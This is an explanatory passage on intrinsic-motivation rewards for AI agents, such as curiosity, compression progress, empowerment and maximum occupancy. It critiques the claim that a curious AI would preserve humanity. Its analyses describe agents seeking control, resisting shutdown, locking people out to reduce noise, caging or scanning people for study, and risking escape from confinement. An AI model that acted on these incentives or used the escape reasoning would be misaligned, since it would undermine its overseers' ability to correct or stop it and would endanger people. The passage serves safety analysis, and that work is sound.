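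Rewarding learning progress is difficult partly because measuring it directly takes a lot of computation. A designer has to retrain a predictor after each observation and see whether it has improved. Elmoznino and colleagues, at Google, tried a method that needs less computation. It uses in-context learning, the ability of a trained sequence model to learn from examples in its input without changing its weights. They compared the model's predictions of later observations with and without a given observation in its input, and used the improvement as the reward for a separate agent that chose what to observe.

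They prove that no practical reward of this kind matches information gain in every environment. The two can differ when chance affects the state of the world and that state carries over to the next step. Suppose an agent fully understands a lift with two buttons. One sends the lift to one of eight floors at random, and the other takes it up one floor, or from the top floor to the bottom. After a random jump, the agent learns nothing new about the lift from seeing the floor number, but it can then predict the next floor, an improvement of 3 bits. By alternating the buttons, the agent could earn those 3 bits repeatedly.

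The problem disappears if the result of each action depends only on the action and the unknown rules, as in many scientific experiments. The reward then approaches the true information gain as the sequence of observations gets longer. In controlled tests, Elmoznino and colleagues used this method to train agents that explored optimally. But in these settings nothing the agent does affects what it can do later, so it cannot accumulate control. We therefore can't infer from these tests whether it would seek control where actions have lasting effects.

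### Searching data for surprises

A reward for surprise can also guide a search without training a model. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) gave a system of language models a dataset and no research question. The system proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs Python code to test it, and uses the result to propose another.

To measure the model's belief in a hypothesis, the researchers asked it 30 times whether the hypothesis was true before showing it the result, and 30 times after. For example, it might answer yes 24 times before and 3 times after. The method starts with one imaginary yes and one imaginary no, so the first belief is 25/32, or 0.78. Adding the second set of answers gives 28/62, or 0.45. The belief has crossed 0.5, so the hypothesis counts as a surprise. If the model had answered yes 9 times after seeing the result, its belief would have been 0.55, and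 the hypothesis would have received no reward.

The system arranges its hypotheses in a tree, each based on earlier results. It can run 500 experiments, and it runs more of them on branches that have produced surprises while still trying neglected branches. On 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, it found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods. People with postgraduate training in science or engineering were surprised by 67% of the discoveries they judged, compared with 11% when the search instead rewarded hypotheses that the model rated as surprising.

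A search for surprises will tend to turn up errors and coincidences, because both can contradict a reasonable belief. The researchers had annotators check 175 experiments, and the annotators judged about 98% of them correctly implemented. This suggests that errors were rare, but a correct analysis can still find a pattern that exists only by chance in one dataset.

The first version also had a simpler fault. It never updated its beliefs between experiments, so it could discover something and then count a consequence of that discovery as another surprise. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system found about 85 surprises on average in runs of 200 experiments. When the researchers showed the model the most similar earlier results before asking what it believed, the number fell by 32. The fault resembles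 that of a compression agent, which can earn repeated reward by forgetting a rule and relearning it, except that this system never learned from its results.

Correcting the reward with updated beliefs led the system to explore different hypotheses, but it found almost the same number of real surprises. After choosing a branch, it still picked its next hypothesis at random from a list. When the system filtered out hypotheses that earlier results had already settled, favored those unlike anything tested before, and removed near-duplicates, it found about 41 more real surprises in runs of 500 experiments, an increase of 31%. The behavior of such a system therefore depends on the options it considers as well as on its reward.

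AutoDiscovery had more freedom than the proposer in Absolute Zero, since it could install software packages for its experiments. But its reward only directed the search and did not change the language models' weights, so the models could not learn from it that more data or computing power would lead to more surprises. A model trained on the same reward over long projects, with access to real laboratories, could learn this.

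### Looking for control-seeking

These researchers mostly measured discoveries, deaths, test scores and surprises. To find out whether a curious system seeks control, they would need to give it opportunities to gain control. Amayuelas and colleagues propose a test for curiosity that could serve as a model. The tester gives an agent several actions that are about equally useful for its task and checks whether it prefers the most informative one, then removes the curiosity reward and checks whether the preference disappears.

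A test for control-seeking could offer two actions that are equally useful and informative, one of which also gives the agent lasting access to another computer. In a second version, that computer would contain data the agent could learn from. An agent that chose access only in the second version would be using control as a means to learn. If it chose access in both, the tester would have to check whether the reward favored control or whether the agent had learned in training that access usually leads to more reward later.

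## The claim that a curious AI would preserve humanity

None of these experiments gave a curious system any power over people. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, has argued since 2023 that a very powerful AI would be safer if it were curious, because it would find people too interesting to destroy. Jürgen Schmidhuber also expects people to survive among curious machines, but his reason is that the machines will mostly lose interest in people.

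### Musk's argument

Musk made the argument in April 2023, when he announced plans for a "maximum truth-seeking AI" called TruthGPT. In Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*, he says that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe people out "because we are an interesting part of the universe". That July he launched xAI, whose website gave its goal as understanding "the true nature of the universe", according to Dezeen. Fortune (2023) reported that he told listeners at the time that humanity was probably more interesting than all the solar system's planets, moons and asteroids combined.

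Musk also objected to programming an AI with moral rules instead, for two reasons that the blogger Scott Alexander quotes in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Someone would have to decide whose morality to use, and an AI that had learned one set of values might flip to the opposite set. Alexander sympathises with the first objection but sees little evidence for the second. He adds that a curious AI could also flip, and come to prefer dull moon rocks to people.

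Musk gave his fullest account to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026. To understand the universe, he said, an AI has to exist and be curious. It would therefore want intelligence to last longer, grow larger and take more forms. It would also want to know where humanity was heading, so it would want humanity to continue and expand. He said this outcome was probable but not guaranteed, and that trying was better than not trying.

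Curiosity would give the AI a reason to seek control as a means, since protection, computers and energy are useful to any knowledge-seeker. Musk does not expect people to stay in charge. He told Patel it would be foolish to assume that anyone could control intelligence a million times greater than humanity's.

In October 2026 Elon Musk told the biographer Walter Isaacson that a curious AI would foster humanity to see what it became. But he also said, according to the Chinese translation in TMTPost's *马斯克最新访谈*, that an AI so much smarter than people would probably not care about them, and might leave them alone as people leave chimpanzees in their habitat. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile, because an AI that fostered people to watch them would care what happened to them, at least as a subject of study.

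### Schmidhuber's forecast

In *Falling Walls*, a 2017 essay in Scientific American, Schmidhuber predicts that many curious AIs will invent their own goals and improve themselves quickly. Some will stay fascinated with life, at least until they fully understand it. Most will turn to space, where self-replicating robot factories will transform the solar system and then the galaxy. People will play no significant part in this, which he writes is fine.

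In *Juergen Schmidhuber*, a 2018 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Schmidhuber predicted that machines will first study life and the civilisation that made them. Once they understand both, he said, they will lose interest, and other machines will be their best source of new information. He calls the result "protection through lack of interest". In a later interview, he treated people as a more interesting subject. According to VoiceRank's summary, he expects AI scientists to want to protect life because they will be fascinated by their own origins.

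Schmidhuber compared people to ants when he spoke to the consulting firm BCG. People are smarter than ants but do not set out to kill them, and the world's ants still weigh about as much as its people. The comparison offers some reassurance that humanity would survive, but little that any particular group of people would, since builders destroy ant nests without any interest in ants. Schmidhuber also expects trillions of kinds of AI in intense competition. Even if nearly all of them left the Earth alone, a single kind that wanted the Earth's materials could still harm humanity.

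### Three premises

Musk's conclusion follows if three things are true:

1. The finished system values learning about the universe above everything else.
2. People are a rich source of learning for it, and remain one.
3. Keeping people alive and free teaches it more than any other use of the same matter, energy and time.

Schmidhuber thinks the second premise fails in the long run. He relies instead on the claim that the Earth has too little to offer to interest the machines.

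### What training for curiosity might produce

Alexander doubts that anyone could build a maximally curious AI on purpose. Training rewards behavior, and many different goals can produce the same behavior. Suppose a company rewards an AI whenever it acts curiously, and the AI goes on to uncover Mayan cities in Guatemala and send probes to the moons of Neptune. Alexander lists several goals that would explain this record equally well:

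- The AI wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it is powerful enough, it empties the solar system, because then there is nothing left to be wrong about.
- It is curious about things that exist but not about things that don't. It stops people having children, who would only complicate matters.
- It seeks complexity as measured by a formula. It replaces people with random noise, which scores higher.

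The third case is the noisy-TV problem on a very large scale.

The first case comes from an ambiguity in the word "understand". Suppose an AI is uncertain about 100 bits of the world's future, and 60 of them concern people. If its goal is to have as little uncertainty as possible, killing everyone immediately cuts its uncertainty to 40 bits. If its goal is to learn as much as possible, killing everyone removes up to 60 bits that it could have learned. Musk's argument works only with the second goal, but xAI's mission statement fits either. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026) that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere".

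Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also reject the first premise. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement, they argue that training an AI to seek truth does not make it robustly care about truth. They cite Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations after xAI instructed it not to shy away from well-supported but politically incorrect claims. The episode shows that a company can fail to get the behavior it wants from an instruction. It is weaker evidence about curiosity, since nobody had trained Grok to value knowledge above all else.

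As part of his answer to Patel, Musk said he wants tools that trace a mistake or an attempted deception back to the stage of training that caused it, and he praised Anthropic's work on them. Such tools would help with any goal, including curiosity. But Alexander points out that a curious AI gives its makers less practice than an obedient one. Companies can use obedient systems for office work and correct their faults over many versions, but it is unclear what office work a maximally curious system would do. An obedient AI ordered to be curious would also stop when told to.

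The first premise also matters to Musk's case for building quickly. *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible* (Landymore, 2026) describes a meeting at which Musk told employees that uncontrollable AI was inevitable and that his company therefore had to build it before others did. Landymore objects that being first makes no difference if nobody can control the result. Being first would matter if the builder could fix the AI's values before losing control of it, but Alexander, Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody knows how to do that.

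### A truthful system and a curious one

Musk often conflates the wish for an AI that says what it believes with the wish for an AI whose final goal is knowledge. He was expressing the first wish in the April 2023 interview when he accused OpenAI of "training the AI to lie", as Gizmodo reported. He still draws the same lesson about honesty from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the ship's computer has orders to take the astronauts to a monolith without letting them learn about it, and decides to deliver them dead.

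He connects them by saying that nobody can understand the universe while deluded. That is right about the AI's own beliefs, but it doesn't require the AI to tell people the truth. An agent that wanted to learn how rumors spread might start a false one, and its own beliefs would stay accurate as long as it remembered inventing the rumor.

Patel pressed Musk on this gap, arguing that an AI might design a rocket engine that people could not check, and that training might reward it for lying about the design. Musk replied that physics is the one thing an AI cannot fool. Patel answered that it could still fool people about what it had done. He added that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries, but that this did not make them people anyone should want to gain power.

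Honesty does not require a desire for knowledge either. A system could answer truthfully, admit when it did not know, and do nothing to find out. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now works on safer AI designs at LawZero, told Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" that people can build AI systems without hidden goals. If he is right, designers who want honest answers do not have to build a system that wants knowledge for its own sake.

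### Whether people stay interesting

When Musk defends the second premise, he usually compares people with rocks. He told Patel that Mars is "kind of boring" and that the Earth is much more interesting. Patel replied that the right comparison was with whatever an AI could turn people into. Musk said that eliminating humanity would yield only a few more robots, all alike, and would lose the information humanity holds. But Patel and Mowshowitz both observed that an AI that cared about variety could make its robots different from one another. The premise therefore holds only if people compare well with everything an advanced AI could build, and nobody has evidence about that.

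An AI might also be interested in the wrong things about people. Alexander imagines that fingerprint growth is our most complex feature, while our food culture can be explained by a few facts about taste receptors. The AI might then grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed everyone sludge.

A curious AI could also lose interest in humanity. Alexander gives the example of scientists who have occasionally kept colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats. Once they found out what happened, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown. A knowledge-seeking agent with a finite amount to learn would eventually lose interest too, as would a compression agent, which is bored by anything it fully understands.

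Musk's best reply is that human history is unfinished, so there will always be something new to observe. Whether new events count as learning depends on the agent's objective. Once KL-KSA, the ideal knowledge-seeker, knew the regularities in human behavior, it would treat the remaining surprises as noise and value the next thousand years of history no more than a long run of coin flips.

### Other ways to learn from people

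The third premise is the hardest to defend because an agent can be interested in something and still treat it very badly. Many scientists are interested in fruit flies, for example, but the flies seldom benefit. Alexander suggests that a curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or keep people in tanks. It might also dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then run simulations. He predicts that it would scan everyone, destroy the originals and study the copies. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that happy, healthy, free people are not an efficient means of producing truths.

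Musk's reply about the information lost with humanity does not answer these cases, since a scan would preserve much of that information and a tank would keep the people alive. He also told Patel that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but set up reserves for them instead. But people have also caged chimpanzees and experimented on them. The reserves exist largely because some people care about chimpanzees for their own sake, and an AI devoted only to knowledge would lack that motive.

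His point about the small number of extra robots is stronger. Schmidhuber says that the rest of the solar system receives two billion times more solar energy than the Earth, which gives a way to test the point. Suppose an AI already uses all that energy to learn a trillion bits a year, and that the amount it learns is proportional to the energy it has. Taking the Earth's share would add 500 bits a year. If the AI would learn 5,000 bits in the first year from watching free people, it has good reason to leave the Earth's sunlight to them.

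Suppose that each year of watching people yields 10% less information than the one before. In the 23rd year the gain falls below 500 bits, and the AI would gain more by taking the Earth's resources. Even in the first year, it would prefer an experiment on captive people that yielded 6,000 bits to watching them. The low value of the Earth's resources therefore protects people only from removal, and only while watching them yields more information than those resources would.

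The same calculation counts against Schmidhuber's forecast. An AI with no interest in people would not experiment on them, but it would still gain 500 bits a year by taking the Earth. It would leave the Earth alone only if taking it would lose more bits than that, perhaps because people would fight back or because the machines could gain more by building elsewhere first. No AI will start out with access to the rest of the solar system, either. At first it will depend on the same power stations as people do, and they will be able to switch it off. Both facts give it a reason to control people, however interesting they are.

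### The objective that comes closest

An entropy-seeking agent would never lose interest in people, but it would prefer a random number generator. A version of KL-KSA that considered only deterministic worlds would also stay interested in people, but shuffled cards would interest it in the same way and take fewer resources to maintain.

Compression progress comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "interesting". Schmidhuber illustrates it with red boxes that each contain a new, easily learned pattern, and blue boxes full of white noise. The agent learns to open the next unopened red box. If every person or culture is like a red box, the agent has a reason to seek people out, and perhaps to let new generations appear. But once it has learned the pattern in a box, it has no reason to return to that box or care what happens to it. New patterns unrelated to people would be just as rewarding if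 they were as easy to learn, including any the agent made for itself.

Musk seems to accept that curiosity alone is not enough, since he told Patel that he would also remind Grok to "expand human consciousness". A designer could reward an AI only for what it learned from people who were living as they chose, so that killing, caging or copying them would bring it no reward. The AI might still steer people towards more informative lives, such as ones with more wars, and it would still lose its reason to protect them once it had nothing left to learn. The designer would also have to specify who counts as a person and when a choice is free, which would mean programming morality, something Musk had hoped to avoid.

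## The agent that keeps its options open

So far, no agent has chosen the workshop in its original form. The survival agent enters the vault, the entropy-seeking agent enters the noise room, and the agents rewarded for knowledge or compression enter the archive. An agent would choose the workshop if it were rewarded for being able to set the panel, even if it had no use for the settings.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, proposed such a reward in 2005 and called it empowerment. They wanted one quantity that could guide any animal or machine when it had no particular task. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, they point out that animals strive for dominance, that people and states strive for money and power, and that players of the board game Othello do better with more moves available. Their rule of thumb for anyone who doesn't know what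 to do is to "choose actions leading to higher status, more power, money and control". Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) add in *Empowerment* that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open.

### Actions as a message

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, define the quantity by treating an agent's actions as a message to its own sensors. The agent sends a sequence of *n* actions into the world, and its sensors pick up whatever trace those actions have left:

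$$\mathcal{E}_n=\max_{p(a_1,\ldots,a_n)} I(A_1,\ldots,A_n;\,S_n)$$

Here *A*₁ to *A*ₙ are the actions, *S*ₙ is the sensor reading after the last of them, and *I* is mutual information. The formula maximizes *I* over the probabilities *p* with which the agent could choose its action sequences. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity. It depends on what the agent could do from its present position, not on what it actually does. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same reading has an empowerment of zero, while one that can reliably produce either of two readings has 1 bit.

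Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, explains that empowerment combines variety with controllability. Variety is the entropy of the agent's sensor readings, and controllability is higher when less uncertainty about those readings remains after the agent chooses its actions. In a deterministic world, no uncertainty remains, so the mutual information between actions and readings equals the entropy of the readings. That entropy is largest when all *N* readings the agent can reach are equally likely, which makes empowerment log₂*N*.

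For example, suppose an agent on an endless grid can stay still or step in any of four directions, and its sensor reports its position. It can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 2*n*² + 2*n* + 1 in *n*. It can therefore reach 61 cells in five steps, so its five-step empowerment is log₂61, or about 5.93 bits.

In the workshop, one press leaves two possible settings of the panel, two presses leave four, and three or more leave eight. The agent's empowerment is therefore 1 bit over one step, 2 bits over two, and 3 bits over any longer period. It is zero in the other rooms, where the presses change nothing. In the noise room the flips vary a lot, but the presses do not help to predict them. Allowing for the risk of deletion at the door, the agent expects 2.7 bits of empowerment from the workshop and none from anywhere else, so it enters the workshop.

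If the rules let the agent wait in the hall, it would stay there instead of entering a room. From the hall, in four steps it can enter the noise room, the archive or the vault, or enter the workshop and put the panel into any of its eight settings. These eleven outcomes give it 3.16 bits of empowerment after allowing for deletion, slightly more than the 3 bits it would have in the workshop. Going through a door gives up the other rooms, and an agent that maximises empowerment values options only for being available.

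### Finding the maximum

When chance affects the outcome, the agent has to search for the best probabilities. The standard method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which *Parameter Estimation of Mutual Information Maximized Channels* (2026) sets out as a repeated update:

1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. Calculate how likely each outcome is overall, given those probabilities.
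3. Score each sequence by the Kullback-Leibler divergence of its own outcomes from the overall distribution. The more distinctive its outcomes are, the higher its score.
4. Multiply each sequence's probability by 2 raised to its score in bits, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when further rounds make almost no difference.

Suppose an agent has three actions. The first always turns a lamp on, the second always turns it off, and the third does one or the other at random. If the agent chooses each action with equal probability, the lamp is on half the time, so the first two actions score 1 bit each and the third scores zero. The mutual information is the average score, 0.67 bits. After one update, the third action's probability falls from 1/3 to 1/5 and the information rises to 0.8 bits. After a second update, the probability is 1/9 and the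 information is 0.89 bits. The information approaches 1 bit as the third action's probability approaches zero.

*The channel capacity of the ribosome* (2023), which applies the algorithm to a problem in biology, notes that the information never falls as it approaches the capacity from below. The capacity is also never higher than the highest score, so a program can subtract the current information from that score to find how much further the information can rise, at most. In the lamp example, the highest score is 1 bit from the start.

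Empowerment is hard to compute because there are so many possible action sequences. An agent with 12 actions that looks 15 steps ahead has 12¹⁵ of them, or about 15 thousand trillion. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) tried 1,000 random sequences in a world without chance and counted the different places where the agent ended up. This method can miss rare outcomes. If the agent can reach ten outcomes, its true empowerment is 3.32 bits. But if 91% of sequences lead to one outcome and 1% to each of the others, 50 samples find only four or five outcomes on average, for an estimate of about 2.2 bits. The agent therefore favors outcomes it can reach by many routes, which are also harder to lose.

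For robots with continuous movements, *Efficient Empowerment* (Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt, 2015) replaced the sampling with neural networks that predict a bell curve for the next state. It passed the average and spread of the possible actions through the networks instead of trying the actions one by one, and used a formula to calculate the divergence between the resulting curves.

Variational estimates use a different shortcut. A second network, *q*, sees the result and guesses which actions caused it. Its success gives a lower limit on the information:

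$$I(A;S)\;\geq\;H(A)+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(A\mid S)\right]$$

Suppose the agent chooses among four action sequences with equal probability, so *H*(*A*) is 2 bits. If the guesser gives the right sequence a probability of 0.9 every time, the estimate is 1.85 bits. If it does no better than chance, the estimate is zero. Training the guesser and the choice of actions together raises the estimate towards the true capacity. A poor guesser underestimates the agent's control, so an agent that relies on it may pass up influence it could have had.

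### Balancing, avoiding dead ends and building

In one of the first experiments on empowerment, Klyubin and colleagues measured it in a maze of 10 by 10 cells. One-step empowerment ranged from 1 bit in a dead end, where an agent can only stay or go back, to 2.32 bits in a cell with four exits. Ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.5 to 6.4 bits, or from about 23 to 85 reachable cells, and was generally higher in cells with shorter routes to the rest of the maze.

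They also put a box on the open grid. If the agent couldn't move the box, five-step empowerment fell slightly near it, to as little as 5.86 bits, because the box blocked some paths. If the agent could push it, empowerment near it rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could choose the box's final position as well as its own. The formula has no term for boxes, so a movable object attracts the agent only because the agent can move it.

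Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, found a similar effect in a simulated taxi. Its three-step empowerment ranged from about 2.2 to 4.0 bits. It was generally low in corners and high in the middle of the grid, but it also rose near a waiting passenger and, once the passenger was in the car, near the destination, because the taxi had the extra option of picking up or delivering the passenger there. The taxi would have needed to visit these same places to carry passengers, though nobody had given it that task.

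They also showed that an agent can use empowerment to balance a pole while still learning how its world works. A small push can topple an upright pole in any direction, so the same weak motor can produce a wider range of results from there than from a hanging position. Karl and colleagues, using a faster method, also found that empowerment was highest when the pole was upright and at rest.

Salge and colleagues let agents change their surroundings, in a world of blocks inspired by the video game Minecraft. At each turn, an agent could move, pick up a block, put one down or destroy one. It took whichever action led to the highest estimated empowerment. The researchers gave this rule to three bodies in identical worlds:

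- An agent that could climb one block at a time dug downwards and used the blocks to build staircases to the upper levels.
- An agent that could fly dug out the middle of its world and destroyed the blocks, which were only obstacles to it.
- An agent that could neither climb nor fly usually stayed where it was, since it could never have climbed out of a hole.

The researchers also checked how useful each altered world would have been to the other bodies. The climber's finished world gave the flyer and the non-climber less empowerment than it gave the climber. None of the agents had a reason to harm the others, but a world rebuilt to increase one agent's options may suit another badly.

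In a second experiment, the world was divided by a stream of lava that killed any agent next to it. The agent usually picked up a block, placed it over the stream and crossed to the larger side, typically within 50 turns. Carrying a block gave the agent more options, and so did putting it down over the lava, so the agent built a bridge without aiming to build one at any step.

When the lava spread across the ground, agents built small islands, dug caves and sealed them from above, or stopped the flow with dams and trenches. No agent died in about 50 trials. But the agents had a perfect model of their world, so the trials do not show how well an agent would do with a faulty one.

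### Other agents as noise

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) places several empowered agents in the same world. Each agent treats the others' actions as interference with its own. The paper approximates the physics with linear responses and bell-curve noise, for which engineers have an efficient way to calculate capacity.

Their first world contained two motorised pendulums joined at the tips by an elastic tendon. If one motor was much stronger, its pendulum tended to swing upright and stay there, holding back the weaker one through the tendon. If the motors were of similar strength, both pendulums could reach the top together, but each then usually had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum did.

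The second world contained a flock of 125 agents that tended to turn in the same direction as their neighbors. When the agents did not maximise empowerment, the whole flock soon moved one way and each agent lost most of its control over its own heading. When each agent maximised its empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, a pattern nobody had programmed, and the agents kept much more individual control.

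Maximizing empowerment leads to dominance, even though the objective has no term for dominating anyone, because unpredictable neighbors add noise to the agent's channel. Suppose a person in the workshop reverses each of the agent's presses with a probability of 1 in 10. Each press then carries 0.53 bits instead of 1, and the agent's empowerment falls from 3 bits to 1.6. The agent could recover the other 1.4 bits by locking the person out, or by making the person predictable so that it could adjust for the reversals. Either way, the gain comes directly from reducing the person's influence over the panel.

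### Why survival follows

Salge and colleagues did not penalize agents for dying in their lava experiments. They specified only that a dead agent's commands no longer moved it. All its action sequences then led to the same result, so its empowerment was zero. Klyubin and colleagues had suggested in 2005 that the same assumption could make an agent avoid predators. Empowerment in its original form therefore gives an agent a reason to survive, even though survival is not an explicit part of the objective.

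The agent has this reason only while it has options to protect. An agent that maximizes empowerment values the vault and deletion equally, since both leave it with zero bits. It would enter the workshop even if the risk of deletion at the door were 99%, because a 1% chance of 3 bits is better than nothing. If the vault had a smaller panel, worth 2 bits, the agent would choose the workshop only if the risk were below one third.

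An agent locked in a cell where its actions had no effect would similarly have no reason to resist being switched off, but it would have a strong reason to take almost any risk to get out. Confinement is therefore a doubtful way to control such an agent, because the more tightly it is confined, the less it can lose by attempting a dangerous escape.

### A reward that does not run out

The workshop's panel opens no archive, protects nothing and has no effect outside the room. An agent that maximizes empowerment still goes there because the panel gives it something to control, whereas the knowledge-seeking agent went only when the panel revealed new data. Empowerment rewards control over the world by definition, as long as the agent's sensors respond to the world.

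Salge and colleagues present empowerment as a stand-in for being prepared, and being prepared as a stand-in for an animal's chances of surviving and reproducing. In that account, control is a means to survival, but an artificial agent that maximises empowerment directly seeks control for its own sake and survives in order to keep it. The agent would still seek control even if its designers could guarantee its safety, energy and repairs, so that it didn't need control to get them.

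Knowledge-seeking and empowered agents also differ in when they are rewarded. Suppose an agent does not know whether the wires behind a button are crossed, so that pressing 0 might display either a 0 or a 1. A single press is enough to find out. A knowledge-seeking agent earns 1 bit for this and nothing for later presses. For an empowered agent, the discovery raises the estimated empowerment of a single press from zero to 1 bit, where it stays.

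This agent therefore learns in order to gain control, while the knowledge-seeker did the reverse. One consequence, which Salge and colleagues mention in their 2014 paper, is that an agent may avoid a place because it seems noisy, when exploring it would show that the agent could control it.

If a designer uses empowerment as a reward at every step, as Karl and colleagues suggest, the value of staying switched on does not fade as the agent learns. Suppose an agent can stay in the workshop indefinitely, receives 3 bits of reward at each step, and gives each step 99% of the weight of the one before. Its future is worth 3/(1 − 0.99), or 300 bits, and is still worth that after a million steps, long after the agent has learned everything about the panel. A 5-bit penalty for blocking an off switch eventually deters a knowledge-seeker with a finite amount to learn. To deter the empowered agent, the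 penalty would always have to exceed 300 bits and would have to rise whenever the agent gained more control.

A fixed lifetime would change this, since an agent with three steps left can lose at most three steps of reward. But the possible loss shrinks because less time remains, not because the agent has learned more.

In most of the experiments, the agent moved to whichever neighboring state had the highest empowerment, instead of adding up rewards in this way. Such an agent, too, always has the same reason to avoid an off switch that would take effect at the next step, because being off has zero empowerment and any state with options has more.

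How much more control such an agent seeks depends on how much it already has. An agent with *k* possible actions at each step can have at most *n* × log₂*k* bits of empowerment over *n* steps. Mantiuk and colleagues' empowerment agent stayed in its corner because it had already reached its one-step limit. But Klyubin and colleagues point out that an agent can also increase its empowerment by changing its sensors and actuators. Attaching another arm, for example, would raise the limit by giving the agent more actions.

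The logarithm also makes large gains look small. Multiplying an agent's reachable outcomes by ten adds 3.3 bits, however many bits it already has. An agent with 10 bits would accept a risk of destruction of up to 25% for that gain, but an agent with 100 bits would accept only about 3%. This might make a powerful agent cautious, but it is a weak safeguard, because taking over a second machine as flexible as the first doubles the bits, since every setting of one can be combined with every setting of the other.

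### Using the options instead of keeping them

An empowered agent values options without having any reason to use them. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose the opposite, which they call the maximum occupancy principle. Their agent earns reward for actually taking many different paths:

$$V(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left(\alpha\,H(A\mid s_t)+\beta\,H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\right)\right]$$

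The first entropy measures how varied the agent's actions are, and the second measures how unpredictable their results are. The weights α and β set the balance between the two, and γ discounts later steps. A dead agent can do only one thing, so it earns nothing from then on. An agent that gives enough weight to later steps therefore acts at random when it is safe and precisely when it is in danger.

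The researchers compared the two principles in a separate world of four rooms, with food in a corner of each. The agents used energy at every step and died when it ran out. The occupancy agent stored energy, then traveled through all four rooms. An empowered agent that looked five steps ahead went back and forth between the middle of one room and its food.

The other comparison used a cart with a pole hinged to it. A run ended if the pole leaned more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the edge of its track. The empowered agent kept the pole close to vertical, while the occupancy agent swung it widely from side to side, which the researchers describe as dancing. A third agent, much like a survival agent, received a reward of 1 for each step it stayed alive, and it also kept the pole close to vertical. An observer who saw only the balanced pole could not have told whether the agent's objective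 was to keep its options open or to stay alive.

They differ in the hall. If the occupancy agent counts only its own actions, with α = 1 and β = 0, it earns 1 bit for each random press in any room, even though most presses do nothing. Over twelve steps without discounting, it earns 12 bits in the vault and 10.8 in each of the other rooms. Choosing a door at random also earns reward, so its best policy is to enter the vault 43% of the time and each of the other rooms about 19% of the time. With β = 1, it also earns reward for the coin flips. The noise room is then worth about 22 bits, so the agent nearly always goes there.

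Neither version gets extra reward for controlling the panel, so maximum occupancy rewards control only as a means to keep moving. But the agent's incentive to stay alive doesn't fade as it learns, because a random press earns the same reward on the last day as on the first.

The second entropy can also change how an agent treats others. In another test, an agent could open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. When the agent's objective counted only its own actions, it left the fence open about half the time, because opening and closing the fence gave it more actions to choose from. When the objective gave equal weight to unpredictable results, it left the fence open almost all the time. The researchers call this a basic form of altruism. It depends entirely on the pet being unpredictable, which would make the pet a nuisance to an empowered agent.

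Kiefer argues that the survival instinct in maximum occupancy comes from the way the designer divides the system into actions and states. A body passes through many states as it decays, for example, but the agent gets no reward for them if the model treats death as a single state with no choices. The survival instinct in empowerment similarly depends on a model in which a dead agent's actions have no effect. If an agent expected its old commands to keep running on other machines after it was deleted, it could still have empowerment then, and so have less reason to prevent the deletion.

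### What the measure leaves out

The number of steps an agent looks ahead determines which dangers and opportunities it can detect. Salge and colleagues' agents looked 15 steps ahead and largely ignored the spreading lava until it began to cut off places they could reach. An agent with the same horizon would have no reason to resist a shutdown due in 100 steps. A designer could limit the horizon as a safety measure, but this would also make the agent less capable, and it would still resist once the shutdown came within 15 steps.

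Most calculations also assume that the agent chooses the whole sequence of actions in advance and cannot react to what happens on the way, so they underestimate control that depends on feedback. For example, a driver would seem to have little control over a car on a windy day if every turn of the wheel had to be planned before setting off.

The choice of sensors matters just as much. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes empowerment as the options "available and visible" to an organism. In their earlier experiment with the pushable box, removing the box from the sensor reading made empowerment the same everywhere on the grid, so the agent could still push the box but no longer had a reason to. Designers can therefore limit the kind of control that an agent seeks for its own sake by choosing its sensors. For the block-world agents, only their own position counted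 towards empowerment, so they built things that helped them move. But such an agent would still have an indirect reason to control anything that could get in its way, including people.

An agent that counts only sensor readings can also deceive itself. In the vault, a delusion box that displayed the agent's last twelve presses on a wide enough screen would give it 12 bits of empowerment, four times as much as the workshop offers, even though the agent would control nothing outside the box. The agent would then need the rest of the world only to keep itself and the box running. Calculating empowerment from the state of the world outside the agent would remove this incentive, but the agent would need a reliable way to determine that state.

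Empowerment also doesn't depend on what the options are for. A switch that controls a town's electricity gives 1 bit, while a panel of three colored lamps gives 3. An agent maximizing empowerment would choose the lamps over the switch, or take both if it could, and would have no preference about whether the town had electricity.

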